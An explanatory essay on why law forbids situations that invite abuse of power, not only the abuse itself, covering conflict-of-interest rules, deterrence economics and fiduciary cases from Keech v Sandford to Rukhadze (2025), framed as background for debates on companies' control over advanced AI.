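# Why the law regulates the potential for abuse of power and not only the abuse, and what this implies for control over advanced AI

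## What does it mean to regulate the potential for abuse?

People who hold power over others can abuse it. A trustee can take the trust's money, a judge can favour a friend, and a minister can jail her critics. The law responds in two broad ways. It punishes abuse after it happens, and it forbids or rearranges situations in which abuse would be easy, before anyone has done wrong and whether or not anyone would have. Preventive rules are old and very common. Trustees may not buy the property they look after, judges must withdraw from cases in which they have a stake, and constitutions assign the making, executing and judging of law to different bodies (the *separation of powers*). Lawyers call these rules *prophylactic*, after the medical word for preventive treatment. The choice between prevention and punishment has lately come up again with the few companies that build the most capable AI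 systems, whose control over those systems could be limited now or only after someone misuses it.

### One contract under three laws

Suppose three firms bid to repair a stretch of road, and the official who has to choose between them owns a fifth of one. She gives that firm the contract. Its bid was the lowest, at $4.1 million against $4.3 million and $4.6 million, and it has a decent record. What would an enforcer have to prove against her?

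To convict the official of bribery, a prosecutor must show that she corruptly took or sought something of value in return for an official act. The prosecutor need not show that the public lost anything, since an official who takes money for choosing the best bid is still guilty. But she may have bought her shares years ago, and nobody gave her anything for awarding the contract. Unless a message turns up in which she trades the contract for a payment, the case fails because nobody can prove the bargain or the state of mind that goes with it.

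Now suppose a law forbids officials to award contracts out of favouritism. The enforcer no longer has to prove a bargain, but has to compare the official's award with the one an unbiased official would have made. That is close to hopeless when the firm she holds shares in made the lowest bid. Even if the firm had bid higher, at $4.4 million, she could reply that it had the better engineers, and she might sincerely believe it. The enforcer has to prove both that the shares influenced her and that the public paid more or got a worse road, and she knows more about both than any investigator.

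The third law bars her from the decision. American federal law has such a rule in section 208 of Title 18, the federal criminal code. Under *§ 208. Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, an official commits an offence if she participates "personally and substantially" in a contract, or another particular matter, in which she knows she has a financial interest. So the prosecutor must prove that she worked for the government, took a real part in this award, owned the shares and knew she owned them. The federal ethics office's guide to the statute, *18 U.S.C. § 208*, adds that the interest disqualifies her only if it has a close causal link to the government's action, which is easy to show for someone who owns a fifth of a bidder.

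A share register and a signature would be enough to prove most of this. The prosecutor does have to prove knowledge, which is also a fact about her mind, but it is a much narrower question than motive. It doesn't matter why she chose the firm or whether the public lost by it, and the low bid is no defence. She would have broken the same rule if she had scored all three bids honestly and given the work to a rival.

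According to the ethics office's guide, the bar covers her own shares and also the interests of her spouse, her minor children, her business partner, any organisation she serves as a director or employee, and any firm with which she is discussing a future job. The statute allows exceptions, such as when a superior decides that an interest is too small to matter.

### Harm rules and power rules

Bribery law and the law against biased awards are *harm rules*, which penalise someone only after she has caused harm or committed the abuse. Section 208 is a *prophylactic rule*, which forbids or restructures a risky situation before any harm occurs, whether or not harm would have followed. Here the situation is a *conflict of interest*, in which someone who must judge on another's behalf has an interest that could distort her judgment.

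A rule against the potential for abuse differs from a rule against abuse itself in what counts as the offence. Prosecutors can enforce either one after the contract has gone out. Under section 208, the offence is taking part while holding the shares, which the official and her colleagues can foresee. A colleague who knows about the shares can therefore take the file away from her beforehand, but nobody can take it away on the ground that she is about to be biased.

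The term "harm rule" comes from Samuel Bray, a legal scholar now at the University of Chicago. *Power Rules* (Bray 2010) asks how law can protect a vulnerable person from a powerful one. The law can penalise the powerful person if she does harm, or it can regulate how much power to do harm she builds up. Bray calls the second kind of rule a *power rule*, and part of his definition is that the rule expressly restructures the relation between the two people. Laws that shift power only as a side effect, as when a new railway weakens the only haulier in town, do not count.

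One reason to treat power rules as a separate category, on Bray's account, is that they make it possible to regulate situations in which no rule aimed directly at the harm could work. If the three bids for the road came in at the same price, the choice would depend on marks out of ten for quality. A harm rule would have to specify which of her marks was too high and by how much, and nobody can draft such a rule. Taking her off the panel requires no view about the marks. The same is true of persuasion, one of the fields to which Bray applies the idea. No legislature could write a workable offence of being too persuasive, but it can cap the number of television stations that one owner may hold.

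Bray also claims that power rules are useful even where a harm rule is available, because they make the harm rule more effective. In the contract case, the bar on interested decisions removes most opportunities for self-serving awards, so there are fewer suspicious contracts to investigate. Harm rules, in turn, cover abuses that power rules miss. An official who owns no part of any bidder can still take a cash bribe, and the bar doesn't stop her from taking part in the award, so the bribery law is still needed. In the 2009 edition of the federal code, section 208 appears in a chapter headed "Bribery, Graft, and Conflicts of Interest" (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *§208. Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, 2009), a clear sign that the drafters meant such rules to work together.

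Besides persuasion, Bray applies the framework to bargaining, competition, violence and what he calls relational statuses. These statuses include being a *fiduciary*, someone such as a trustee or company director who must act loyally for another person (the *principal*). The fields have little in common except that in each, the law can target a harm or the power to cause it. A labour statute can set a minimum wage, or it can let workers bargain as a group and leave the wage to be negotiated. A criminal code can punish shootings, and it can also forbid people convicted of violence to own guns. Bray does not claim that power rules are always better, and he counts overbreadth among their drawbacks.

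The overbreadth arises because outsiders often can't tell when someone has abused their power. *The Law and Economics of Power*, by D'Antoni and Iacobucci, looks at relationships in which one person accepts another's discretion over them, as an employee does with an employer or a student with a professor. People accept this because someone has to make decisions using information that no outsider can check. But nobody sensible would accept it if the powerful party were free to strike any deal with the weaker one. A professor who was allowed to sell grades, for example, would soon charge for them. So there have to be limits on what the two may exchange, and because outsiders lack the information to enforce those limits only against actual abuse, the limits end up broader than the abuse. D'Antoni and Iacobucci's example is the ban on romance between the two parties, which applies even if both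 consent. The ban blocks some relationships that would have done no harm, but they accept that loss in return for a guarantee that the weaker party wants before she accepts the other's discretion.

### Four kinds of prophylactic rule

Every power rule is prophylactic, but some prophylactic rules do not change anyone's power. An order to sell her shares would remove the road official's reason to misuse her authority over contracts but leave that authority unchanged. It helps to sort prophylactic rules by what they change, which is usually one of four things: motive, the division of power, its accumulation or its visibility.

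Rules on motive separate the decision from the interest that might bend it. *Divestment* does this by making the official sell the interest. *Recusal*, the withdrawal of a judge or official from a decision because of a conflict of interest, does it by giving the decision to someone else. Section 208 leaves the official to pick. She can keep the shares or keep the file. (Recusal is a power rule too, if a small one, because for that one decision she has no power left.)

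Rules on division prevent any one person or body from completing the abuse alone. In the road department, that might mean a second signature on every contract. In a national government, it means separate branches. Thapar (2023), a federal appeals judge, traces the American version to the founders' own experience of abuse by a single actor with unchecked power. The founders split power between the federal government and the states, then split federal power between Congress, the President and the courts. He argues that the rights listed in the Constitution would be worth very little without those limits.

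*Rights and Votes* (Levinson 2012) compares two ways to protect a vulnerable group. A *right*, like a harm rule, prohibits certain outcomes. *Votes*, Levinson's term for any arrangement that gives the group influence over a decision, from the ballot to a veto in the legislature, change who decides. James Madison, the main architect of the American Constitution, relied on the structure of government because he doubted that a majority would respect a right that stood in its way when no stronger force existed to make it. Levinson thinks rights and votes can often substitute for each other, though imperfectly. Votes give influence over many issues but guarantee nothing, while rights can offer a guarantee but only on a few issues. Votes also do little for a lone individual or a very small minority, and a group strong enough to block a decision can demand concessions from everyone else in return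 for its consent.

Rules on accumulation stop anyone from building up too much power, by whatever means and with whatever intentions. Term limits cap time in office, so a president must leave after two terms even if they have governed well. Merger control applies the same idea to companies. According to the Mercatus Center, early American antitrust statutes (the laws against monopoly and cartels) did not specifically address mergers, and the infrequent challenges to mergers had limited success. Modern merger law forbids a deal whose effect *may be* to lessen competition substantially, so the authorities can stop it before the merged company raises prices.

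Disclosure, the main rule on visibility, is the least restrictive of the four. The official keeps her shares and her authority and only has to publish what she owns. The rule then depends on other people to act on that information, such as a losing bidder or a journalist who reads the register, or a superior who reassigns the file. Disclosure relies on harm rules more than any other prophylactic rule does, because it also produces the evidence a prosecutor would need.

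| Abuse | Harm rule | Prophylactic rule |
|---|---|---|
| An official steers a contract to her own firm | Bribery law; a law against biased awards | A bar on taking part in the decision (motive) |
| A trustee buys trust land too cheaply | Liability for the trust's loss | A ban on buying trust property, even at a fair price (motive) |
| A government jails a critic | Damages for retaliatory arrest | Courts outside the government's control (division) |
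| A president rigs a vote to stay in office | Prosecution for election fraud | A term limit (accumulation) |
| A dominant company drives out rivals and raises prices | A ban on monopolising conduct | Merger control (accumulation) |
| A legislator sells his vote to a donor | Bribery law | A public register of donations (visibility) |

### The mix

Most legal systems regulate both abuse and the potential for it, but they differ in how much weight they give to each. Even American constitutional law, which pays close attention to structure, contains many harm rules. *Constitutional Private Law* (2025) lists claims for selective prosecution, retaliatory arrest and employment discrimination among them, and each of these claims arises when an official has wronged a particular person.

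The mix can also change within one country, and Americans have lately argued about it most openly in antitrust. Congress had already changed the mix in 1936 with the Robinson-Patman Act. *Regulating Beyond the Rule of Reason* recounts that the Act removed the requirement to prove that discriminatory discounts had harmed competition. For most other conduct, the courts kept to the *rule of reason*, under which a judge weighs the effects of a practice case by case.

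A group of reformers, the Neo-Brandeisians (after Louis Brandeis, a Supreme Court justice who distrusted big business), want to move much more of the field away from that approach. Crane (2024), in *The Radical Challenge to the Antitrust Order*, describes a programme that would bring back bright-line prohibitions and put a norm against domination (roughly, one party's unchecked power over another, used or not) in place of the commitment to competition. Lambert and Cooper (2024) give as an example the Federal Trade Commission's proposal to ban agreements that stop workers from joining a rival employer. Under such a ban nobody would have to show that a given agreement had hurt a given worker. (A federal court set the finished rule aside before it took effect.)

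The reformers complain that enforcers who look for short-term price effects will miss a slow rise in market concentration that hurts consumers later. The Cato Institute's *Neo-Brandeisianism's Democracy Paradox* replies that the present standard can cover such harms and that the fault is in how enforcers apply it. The European Union's Digital Markets Act of 2022 bans the largest online platforms from a list of practices, and the regulator need not show that any of those practices has damaged competition.

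## Why not simply punish abuse when it happens?

Preventive rules restrict many people who would never have abused their position. Punishment looks fairer because it falls only on those who did, and a government that wants less abuse can always threaten a harsher penalty. How much a harsher penalty reduces abuse is partly a matter of arithmetic.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose an official can steer a large contract and make $10 million from it. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968 and revived the economic study of law enforcement, treats an offence as a choice like any other. A person commits it if she expects to do better that way than by spending her time and money on something else. If she cares only about the average outcome (economists call such a person *risk neutral*), a threat deters her when

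p × S ≥ G

Here p is the probability that the authorities catch and punish her, S is the sanction (everything she then loses, including any proceeds she has to hand back), and G is her gain.

With a 5% chance of punishment, the sanction has to reach $200 million, because 5% of $200 million is $10 million. But suppose everything a court could take from her, proceeds included, comes to $20 million. Her expected loss is then $1 million, and the crime is a bargain. (These figures are illustrative, as are the ones that follow for her case.)

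A sanction of G/p would stop every such abuse. Economists often recommend a fine of h/p instead, the harm divided by the probability of detection. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, give this as the best fine for a risk-neutral offender and trace the formula to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. Someone who faces that fine will harm others only if she gains more than they lose. That makes sense for activities like driving or manufacturing, where some harm is worth tolerating, but few people would say the same of corruption. The formula also makes the problem worse here by raising the fine, because corrupt schemes often destroy more than they yield. If this one costs the public $30 million, the fine is $600 million.

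Part of the appeal of punishment is that a government can save money on investigators by raising fines, which costs almost nothing. It could halve p, double S, and leave the expected loss unchanged. This stops working once the fine takes everything the offender owns. The government then needs prison, which Polinsky and Shavell would use only once the offender's wealth runs out, because prisons are expensive. To deter our official, the sentence would have to be as unwelcome to her as losing another $180 million. Adding years may not be enough. Polinsky and Shavell point out that the first years may hurt the most, because of the stigma, and that people give little weight to years far in the future. Very long sentences for modest offences also strike many people as unfair, and Becker suggests that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict.

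The alternative is to raise p. If the official has $20 million to lose, deterring her takes a 50% chance of punishment, which is hard to achieve when her misconduct looks like an ordinary exercise of judgment. Courts also make mistakes, and Polinsky and Shavell show that both wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions weaken the threat. If courts wrongly acquit a share *a* of the guilty people they try and wrongly convict a share *c* of the innocent, the expected sanction that deters shrinks to (1 − a − c) × p × S. Wrongful convictions reduce deterrence because an official gains less by staying honest if she might be punished anyway. With 30% wrong acquittals and 20% wrong convictions, the threat is halved, so the required sanction rises from $200 million to $400 million. Error rates that high are easier to imagine in a trial about whether someone scored three bids sincerely than in a murder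 trial.

The official also acts on her estimate of p, which may be wrong. Field studies of audits have tested how much behaviour changes when the chance of detection visibly rises.

### Liability or regulation

Steven Shavell, a law and economics scholar at Harvard, analyzed when such a threat is enough. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), he compares liability, the duty to pay for harm after causing it, with rules that regulate a risky activity beforehand. He finds that the choice depends on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the person who causes harm could pay for it, whether she might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run. Shavell was writing about accidents, and this report extends his argument to abuse of power.

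Inability to pay and the chance of escape are the official's two advantages. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, combines them in one expression. Someone who does harm h, owns assets y and faces suit with probability q expects to pay

q × min(h, y)

that is, q times whichever is smaller, the harm or her assets. For the official this is 5% of $20 million, so she treats $30 million of public loss as if it were $1 million. The same is true of a careless factory owner, who will spend on safety only what a $1 million risk would justify.

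The effect of regulation in Shavell's model does not depend on q or y, because nobody may carry on the activity without meeting the standard. But the regulator cannot see how much risk each party poses and has to set one standard suited to the average, so fairly harmless people take too much care and dangerous people take too little. Regulation therefore works better than liability when q or y is low enough or when the parties pose similar risks, and worse otherwise.

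The knowledge factor often favours waiting until harm occurs. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, gives the example of an exposed live wire. If the state does not know how likely people are to step on the wire, it will struggle to choose the right penalty for leaving it there, while an actual injury is good evidence of danger. Knowledge favours acting earlier when only the state knows that an insecticide causes cancer, since the threat of punishment cannot deter people from a risk they are unaware of. A conflict of interest looks more like the wire. The official may know much better than any regulator whether her shares would sway her, and a bar on taking part makes no use of that knowledge, which is a good argument against prophylactic rules.

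Shavell's account of fire safety gives part of the answer. Regulators require sprinklers in hotels because they can judge a sprinkler's value with some confidence and easily check that it is there. They normally don't regulate details such as how much wood the owner stores in the basement. Shares in a bidder are also easy to check, since anyone with access to the register can find them, though they are only a crude guide to who will cheat.

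Administrative cost can favour either punishing harm or preventing it. Most dangerous behaviour harms nobody, so a system that waits for harm has far fewer cases to deal with. Shavell guesses that there would be at least a thousand times as many cases if the law tried to deal with all the carelessness that might lead to an ordinary injury claim. But prevention sometimes costs less. He points out that a fence may keep people from polluting a reservoir at much less cost than police patrols, whereas putting a police officer in every car to prevent bad driving would be absurdly expensive. Taking a file away from an official who has a personal stake in it is similar to building the fence, provided a competent colleague is free to handle it. Requiring a second official to sit beside her for every decision would be much more expensive, like putting an officer in every car.

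### When to step in

The law can intervene at more than two stages. Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, classifies methods of enforcement by the type of sanction, who brings the action, and the stage at which it comes. His 2003 chapter follows the same outline and distinguishes three stages. The state can prevent an act, penalise it whether or not harm follows, or respond only after harm occurs.

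One reason to penalise an act that may turn out to be harmless is that a penalty imposed only after harm may need to be larger than the person can pay. In Shavell's example, an act brings someone a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so she ought not to do it. If she pays only when harm occurs, she needs assets of at least 500 to be deterred, because a 10% chance of losing 500 offsets the benefit of 50. If she faces a certain sanction of 100 for the act itself, assets of 50 are enough.

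Section 208, the federal bar on officials deciding matters in which they have a financial interest, penalises an act in this sense, and the act is easier to prove than the abuse. Suppose investigators can catch 60% of officials who award contracts while holding shares in a bidder. The sanction needed to deter our official then falls from $200 million to about $16.7 million, which she can pay. But an official who held the same shares and chose honestly would face the same penalty, which would be grossly unjust.

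Prevention avoids this. If a superior gives the file to someone else, there is no offence to detect and nobody to fine, so neither p nor S matters. Polinsky and Shavell discuss measures of this kind as *incapacitation*, the removal of people from positions in which they could cause harm, for example by taking away a driving licence or a company's right to operate in a market. They note that, as a matter of economic logic, this reasoning might justify imprisoning a dangerous person who has committed no crime. They reply that in practice a past offence may be a good basis for predicting what someone will do, which is a reason to wait for one.

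That reply does not apply neatly to conflicts of interest, where the danger comes from the official's situation and may exist on her first day at work. The stronger reason to treat her case differently is that prevention takes little from her. She loses one file under a rule that applies to everyone who holds such shares, without any judgment of her character, whereas a prisoner loses his liberty because someone has judged him dangerous.

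Punishment is still worth keeping, because Shavell expects regulation and liability to work best together in many settings. A restaurant with few assets needs a rule that makes it install sprinklers, while liability gives richer restaurants a reason to clear away oily rags that no inspector will see. In his 1983 model, parties who pose a large risk take more care than the rules require because they fear having to pay, so the regulator can set a lower standard than it would without liability. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell 2011) similarly concludes that the state should use liability fully and tax risky activities only to make up for the suits that nobody brings.

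In the 1983 model, though, liability changes nobody's behaviour when q or y is very low, so regulation alone does just as well as the two together. With accidents, this applies to a firm that has almost no assets or one whose pollution nobody can trace. Liability may also fail to change a powerful politician's behaviour, but for a different reason.

### Abuse that disables its own punishment

The argument so far assumes that offenders can't influence p, the probability of punishment. But people who expect punishment sometimes retaliate against the enforcer or bribe them. Shavell observes that criminals often retaliate against anyone who tries to sanction them, which is one reason to leave enforcement to the police rather than victims. Polinsky and Shavell consider bribery, which weakens deterrence because the offender pays the inspector less than the fine. The state can't compensate by raising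 the fine if it is already at its maximum.

A head of government may be able to do much more. Suppose a president postpones an election, and that with probability r the move succeeds so well that he can dismiss the prosecutor or fill the court with friends. He faces the original threat only if it fails to do so, and the expected sanction falls to

(1 − r) × p × S

Deterring a gain of $10 million at a 5% chance of punishment takes a sanction of $200 million. If the offender also has a 50% chance of capturing the court, the sanction has to be $400 million, and if that chance is 90%, it has to be $2 billion. As the chance of capture approaches 100%, no sanction is large enough. Prison doesn't solve the problem, because sentences would have to grow by the same factor. Better investigators don't solve it either. Even if they caught every abuse, a president with a 90% chance of capturing the court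 would face an expected sanction only a tenth as large as the one on the books.

Harsher penalties can backfire, because they give a ruler more reason to disable the court. Polinsky and Shavell make the related point that kidnapping must carry a lighter penalty than kidnapping and murder, so that kidnappers have a reason not to kill their victims. A ruler who already expects to die in prison for theft has little to lose by cancelling the vote that would remove him.

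In its strongest form, the constitutional argument is that safeguards have to come first because it may be too late to act once abuse has occurred, and in the extreme case abuses "will immunize themselves from correction" (Vermeule 2013, *Constitutional Rulemaking Without a Style*). Vermeule also weighs this argument against the risks of precaution itself.

How much this matters depends on the office. The road official can hide documents, but she can't abolish the court that would try her, so her r is close to zero. A large company might lobby to cut its regulator's budget, so its r is higher. It is highest for people who command the army or the police, or who appoint the judges. Since r tends to grow with the power a person already has, punishment is weakest against those who could do the most damage. A constitution that puts the courts outside the president's control tries to keep his r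 low, and the harm rules against him depend on that protection.

Some rulers who capture the courts later lose power and stand trial, so r is seldom exactly 1. But a trial that may come in twenty years is a weak deterrent, and the damage may be permanent by then.

Irreversible harm is a problem even when the courts survive. A low chance of detection matters less when people repeat the offence. If each theft carries an independent 5% chance of detection, a clerk who steals twenty times has a 64% chance of getting caught, and the employer can then recover some of the money and dismiss him. When an abuse does all its damage at once, the authorities have only one 5% chance of catching the offender. If they do catch him, they can punish him, but punishment cannot undo a harm such as the killing of a critic.

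### How common does abuse have to be?

These weaknesses of punishment are not enough to justify a preventive rule, because such a rule has drawbacks of its own and most of the people it restricts would have behaved well.

Take a government with 1,000 posts whose holders could each commit one serious abuse a year. An abuse does $30 million of harm. A preventive rule would cost $0.2 million per post each year in paperwork, delay and lost expertise, or $200 million in all, and would prevent 70% of abuses. These numbers are again only illustrative. The rule pays for itself when the harm it prevents at an average post is worth more than its cost there:

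abuse rate × 70% × $30 million > $0.2 million

The rule breaks even if about 0.95% of officials (0.2 divided by 21) would abuse the post in a given year.

| Abuse rate | Abuses without the rule | Abuses prevented | Harm avoided | Cost of the rule | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 14 | $420m | $200m | $220m gain |
| 0.95% | 9.5 | 6.7 | $200m | $200m | roughly zero |
| 0.5% | 5 | 3.5 | $105m | $200m | $95m loss |

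At 0.5% the government would do better to put up with five abuses a year and prosecute the ones it finds. This follows from the same reasoning that supports the rule at 2%. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* similarly concludes that when a dangerous product is very unlikely to cause harm, lawsuits after the fact may be cheaper than writing and enforcing regulations.

The abuse rate in this calculation must be the rate that remains when abuse is already punished. Where courts are honest and auditors are good, the threat of punishment may already deter most would-be offenders, so a further rule will prevent less abuse than in a country where nobody fears prosecution. The rule may also prevent fewer than 70% of abuses. If half the officials it would have stopped find a way round it, say by putting the shares in a cousin's name, it prevents only 35% and the break-even rate doubles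 to about 1.9%.

The size of the harm matters most. If each abuse did $3 billion of damage instead of $30 million, and the rule cost the same, the break-even rate would fall to about 0.0095%, or one abuse a year in some 10,500 posts. The case for prevention can therefore be strong for a presidency even if nearly all presidents leave office on time. But the argument is also easiest to misuse here, because nobody can measure a rate of one in 10,000 from a few dozen presidencies, and anyone who wants a rule can justify it by imagining a bigger disaster. A rule for such an office may also cost far more than $0.2 million, since a president whom others can block may fail to act in an emergency.

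### Outside the calculation

The deterrence condition assumes an offender who knows what she is doing. No increase in S will deter an official whose shares influence her without her noticing, because she does not think the threat applies to her. Giving the file to a colleague protects against this bias as well as it does against a plan to steal.

Counting abuses also leaves out public trust. A losing bidder who learns about the shares can't tell an honest award from a crooked one. If he stops bidding, the public pays more for its roads, even though the official did nothing wrong. In principle an economist could count avoiding this loss as a benefit of the rule, but the loss is hard to measure.

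A deeper objection is that the break-even calculation counts only what powerful people do. People whose ruler can jail them at will might have a complaint even in years when he jails nobody. They may watch what they say and flatter the right people, and on some accounts the ruler wrongs them even if they do neither. The calculation would put the harm in those years at zero.

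## Why must an honest trustee give up a profit that harmed no one?

A trustee who profits from his position must usually give up the profit, even if he acted honestly, the trust lost nothing and his work made it richer. The break-even calculation gives little support to this rule, which takes money from people who did not abuse their position. English courts have nevertheless applied it for three centuries, and in 2025 the UK Supreme Court refused to relax it.

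### Conflict, profit and consent

Trustees, company directors, solicitors and agents are all fiduciaries, and two rules apply to them. The *no-conflict rule* forbids a fiduciary to act for his principal in a matter where his own interest may conflict with the principal's. *Causation and the fiduciary 'No Profit' rule* (Wilde, 2025) takes the classic statement of this rule from a case decided in 1854 by the House of Lords, then the highest court. A railway company in Aberdeen had ordered iron brackets for its track from a firm in which the railway's chairman was a partner. As a director he had to get the lowest price, but as a partner he wanted the highest. The Lords held that the firm could not enforce the contract, and the company did not have to show that the price was unfair. Letting the principal undo the deal is still the usual remedy, so the rule works much like section 208 without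 the criminal penalty.

Under the *no-profit rule*, a fiduciary who profits from his position owes the profit to his principal unless the principal gave fully informed consent to his keeping it. Lord Briggs, who wrote the leading judgment in the UK Supreme Court's *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners GP Ltd* (2025), illustrates the limits of the rule with a company director who bets on horses. If the company makes cars, the director may bet in his free time and keep his winnings. If it runs a racing stable and he bets on what he learns at work, the winnings belong to the company from the moment he collects them. The company therefore need not prove any loss, and it can generally claim the money ahead of his other creditors if he goes bankrupt.

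Both rules are much less harsh than they sound, because the principal can consent. The director can tell the company what he wants to do and ask for permission. The rules therefore mostly move the decision about a deal from the fiduciary to the principal, rather than forbid it.

But the consent must actually be given, and with full knowledge of the facts. Gray, a director of a Canadian mining company, had issued himself large blocks of its shares at an 80% discount and resold them at much higher prices. The company later settled with him without knowing all the facts. When it sued anyway, Gray argued that the other directors had been desperate for cash and would have accepted the same terms if he had told them everything. The Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Canada, replied in 1952 that there might be some truth in this but it was "an irrelevant speculation".

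Lawyers disagree about whether the no-profit rule is part of the no-conflict rule or a separate rule. *Accounting for Profits* (2025), a note in the Cambridge Law Journal, says the distinction seldom matters because a fiduciary who profits from his position almost always has a conflict of interest too.

### Three cases without proven dishonesty

Lawyers usually trace the no-profit rule to *Keech v Sandford* (1726). A trustee held the lease of a market for a child. Before it ran out, he asked the landlord to renew it for the child, but the landlord refused. The trustee then took a new lease for himself. Lord King, the Lord Chancellor, ordered him to give the child the lease and the profits he had made from it.

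Lord King did not accuse the trustee of fraud, and he admitted it might seem hard that the trustee was "the only person of all mankind" who could not have the lease. But he thought it obvious what would follow if trustees could take leases that landlords had refused to renew for the trust. Lord Leggatt, another of the judges in *Rukhadze*, explains that a trustee might arrange for the landlord to refuse, or might not try very hard to get the renewal. Nobody could prove the lack of effort, because a half-hearted request can get the same refusal as an earnest one, and often only the trustee knows which he made.

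The House of Lords applied the rule to company directors in *Regal (Hastings) v Gulliver* (1942). Regal owned a cinema and wanted the leases of two more, which it planned to hold through a subsidiary. The landlord insisted that either the directors guarantee the rent personally or the subsidiary have at least £5,000 of paid-up capital. The directors didn't want to give guarantees and concluded that Regal could find only £2,000, so they bought shares in the subsidiary themselves to make up the difference. The venture did well, and they sold their shares at a profit.

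Regal, by then under new owners, sued them for it. The directors won in the lower courts, which accepted that they had acted in good faith and that Regal could not otherwise have made the investment. They lost in the House of Lords. Lord Russell said that liability arose "from the mere fact of a profit having, in the stated circumstances, been made". It did not depend on fraud, on whether the profit would otherwise have gone to the company, or on whether the company had suffered or gained. The directors could have protected themselves by getting the approval of a shareholders' meeting, which would have been a formality since they apparently held most of the shares.

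*Boardman v Phipps*, a 1966 House of Lords decision, is even harder to accept. Boardman was solicitor to a family trust that owned a minority stake in a badly run textile company. While acting for the trustees, he learned that the shares were worth far more than their price if someone took control and sold off parts of the business. The trust had neither the power nor the money to buy more shares, and one trustee said he would not consider it under any circumstances. So Boardman and one of the beneficiaries bought nearly all the other shares, carried out the plan, and made a large return for every shareholder, including the trust.

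Another beneficiary sued, and the House of Lords, by three votes to two, made the pair account for their profit. Boardman had used information and an opportunity that came to him as the trust's agent, without the informed consent of all the trustees. Two had agreed to the purchase, and the third very probably would have agreed if Boardman had asked her properly. The pair's honesty was no defence, though it probably helped them get the "liberal" allowance that the courts gave them for their work and skill.

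### The $179 million profit

The defendants in *Rukhadze* were much less sympathetic. Arkadi Patarkatsishvili, a wealthy Georgian businessman, died in 2008 and left assets around the world, many of them hidden and some claimed by governments. His family would pay a large reward to anyone who could find the assets and defeat the claims. An investment company owned by Eugene Jaffe began the work while it was still negotiating a contract with the family.

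Irakli Rukhadze, Igor Alexeev and Benjamin Marson did much of this work in senior roles for Jaffe's businesses, but then fell out with him. Before they left in May 2011, they decided to get the contract for themselves and disparaged Jaffe to the family. They then continued the recovery work on their own account. They signed a contract in October 2012, and the family paid them out in 2018.

The companies on Jaffe's side sued. The trial judge put the defendants' net profits at $179 million. She let them keep 25% as an *equitable allowance*, a discretionary payment for a fiduciary's work and skill, and ordered them to pay the rest, about $134 million plus interest.

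On appeal the defendants asked for a *but-for test*, under which a fiduciary would owe only the profits he would not have made without his breach of duty. They argued that they would still have won the contract if they had resigned before doing anything disloyal, so they owed nothing. Failing that, they argued that they owed no more than half, because the trial judge had found that the two sides would most likely have agreed to share the profits equally if everyone had behaved properly.

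All seven justices of the UK Supreme Court dismissed the appeal. Lord Briggs, with whom three others agreed, held that the profits had belonged to the principals all along, so there was no loss to measure and no reason to ask what would have happened without the breach. Lord Burrows did not share this view, but Wilde reports that he explained it by comparing the profit to a debt. Someone who owes £100 can't avoid paying by showing that the lender would have made it a gift.

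Lord Briggs was also worried about incentives. As things stand, a fiduciary considering a side deal knows that he will almost certainly lose the profit if he goes ahead without consent. Under a but-for test, he might keep it by showing that he could have resigned sooner or that his principal would have consented. He would usually know more about these matters than his principal, and few principals would pay for an expensive lawsuit that might end in "a judicial slap on the wrists". Lord Briggs doubted the defendants' suggestion that a public finding of disloyalty would be deterrent enough, pointing out that many of these disputes go to private arbitration or mediation.

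Lord Briggs did require some link between the position and the profit. In a 2020 Singapore case, three brothers were trustees of an estate that held a tiny stake in three companies. They voted the estate's shares in favour of their own paid directorships without asking their sisters, who were also beneficiaries. The majority shareholders would have appointed the brothers anyway, and the court let them keep the pay. He accepted the result because the estate's votes played no significant part in the appointments. A court could establish this without asking what would have happened otherwise.

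Three justices reached the same outcome by other routes. Lord Leggatt thought the law already contained a but-for test and that the defendants had misapplied it. If a driver doing 40 miles an hour in a 30 zone hits a pedestrian, a court asks what would have happened at 30, not what would have happened if the driver had stayed at home. The court changes only the wrongful part of what happened. The defendants were free to resign, so the wrongful part was taking the contract. Without the contract they would have made no profit, so they lose under the test they relied on.

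According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, Lord Burrows saw paying over the profit as a remedy for a wrong, but the test for it did not take account of money the fiduciary might have made lawfully instead. He thought principle and policy justified *Regal* and *Boardman*. Lady Rose thought the defendants' real complaint was that their formal roles, adopted for tax or similar reasons, did not match how they did business. She would leave any change to Parliament, which had recently written the rules for directors into the Companies Act 2006.

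Wilde is not persuaded by the majority. He argues that Lord Briggs expressly rejected only the weak claim that the defendants *could* have made the same money lawfully. In his view, the better claim was that they *would* have agreed a half share, which the majority never considered separately. He thinks the defendants should arguably have owed only half, since losing some $90 million is still a deterrent. By contrast, Stevens (2025), in *Rukhadze*, a message to other private-law scholars on the day of the judgment, called the result clearly right and preferred Lord Briggs's analysis to the rest.

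### What the strictness is for

Lord Briggs justifies the rule as a way to deter fiduciaries from giving in to temptation. An honest fiduciary must give up his profit because any exemption for him would also cover people who are good at seeming honest. On this account, his loss is a regrettable side effect of controlling others, and it would be pointless if courts could reliably tell honest fiduciaries from those who only seem honest.

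Lord Leggatt objects to justifying the rule by deterrence, which reminds him of Voltaire's joke about the English shooting an admiral to encourage the others. He asks why, if deterrence were a proper aim of this part of the law, a court should not take three times the profit.

Taking exactly the gain cannot satisfy the deterrence condition unless detection is certain. The equitable allowance weakens deterrence further by letting the fiduciary keep some of the profit. The defendants in *Rukhadze* kept about $45 million from a contract that they had pursued in bad faith, although Lord Burrows, according to *Accounting for Profits*, thought a court should not ordinarily give an allowance for a deliberate or cynical breach. The no-profit rule deters mainly by making cases easy to win, which raises the chance that a fiduciary has to pay. Deterrence therefore explains why honesty is no defence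 better than it explains how much the fiduciary has to pay.

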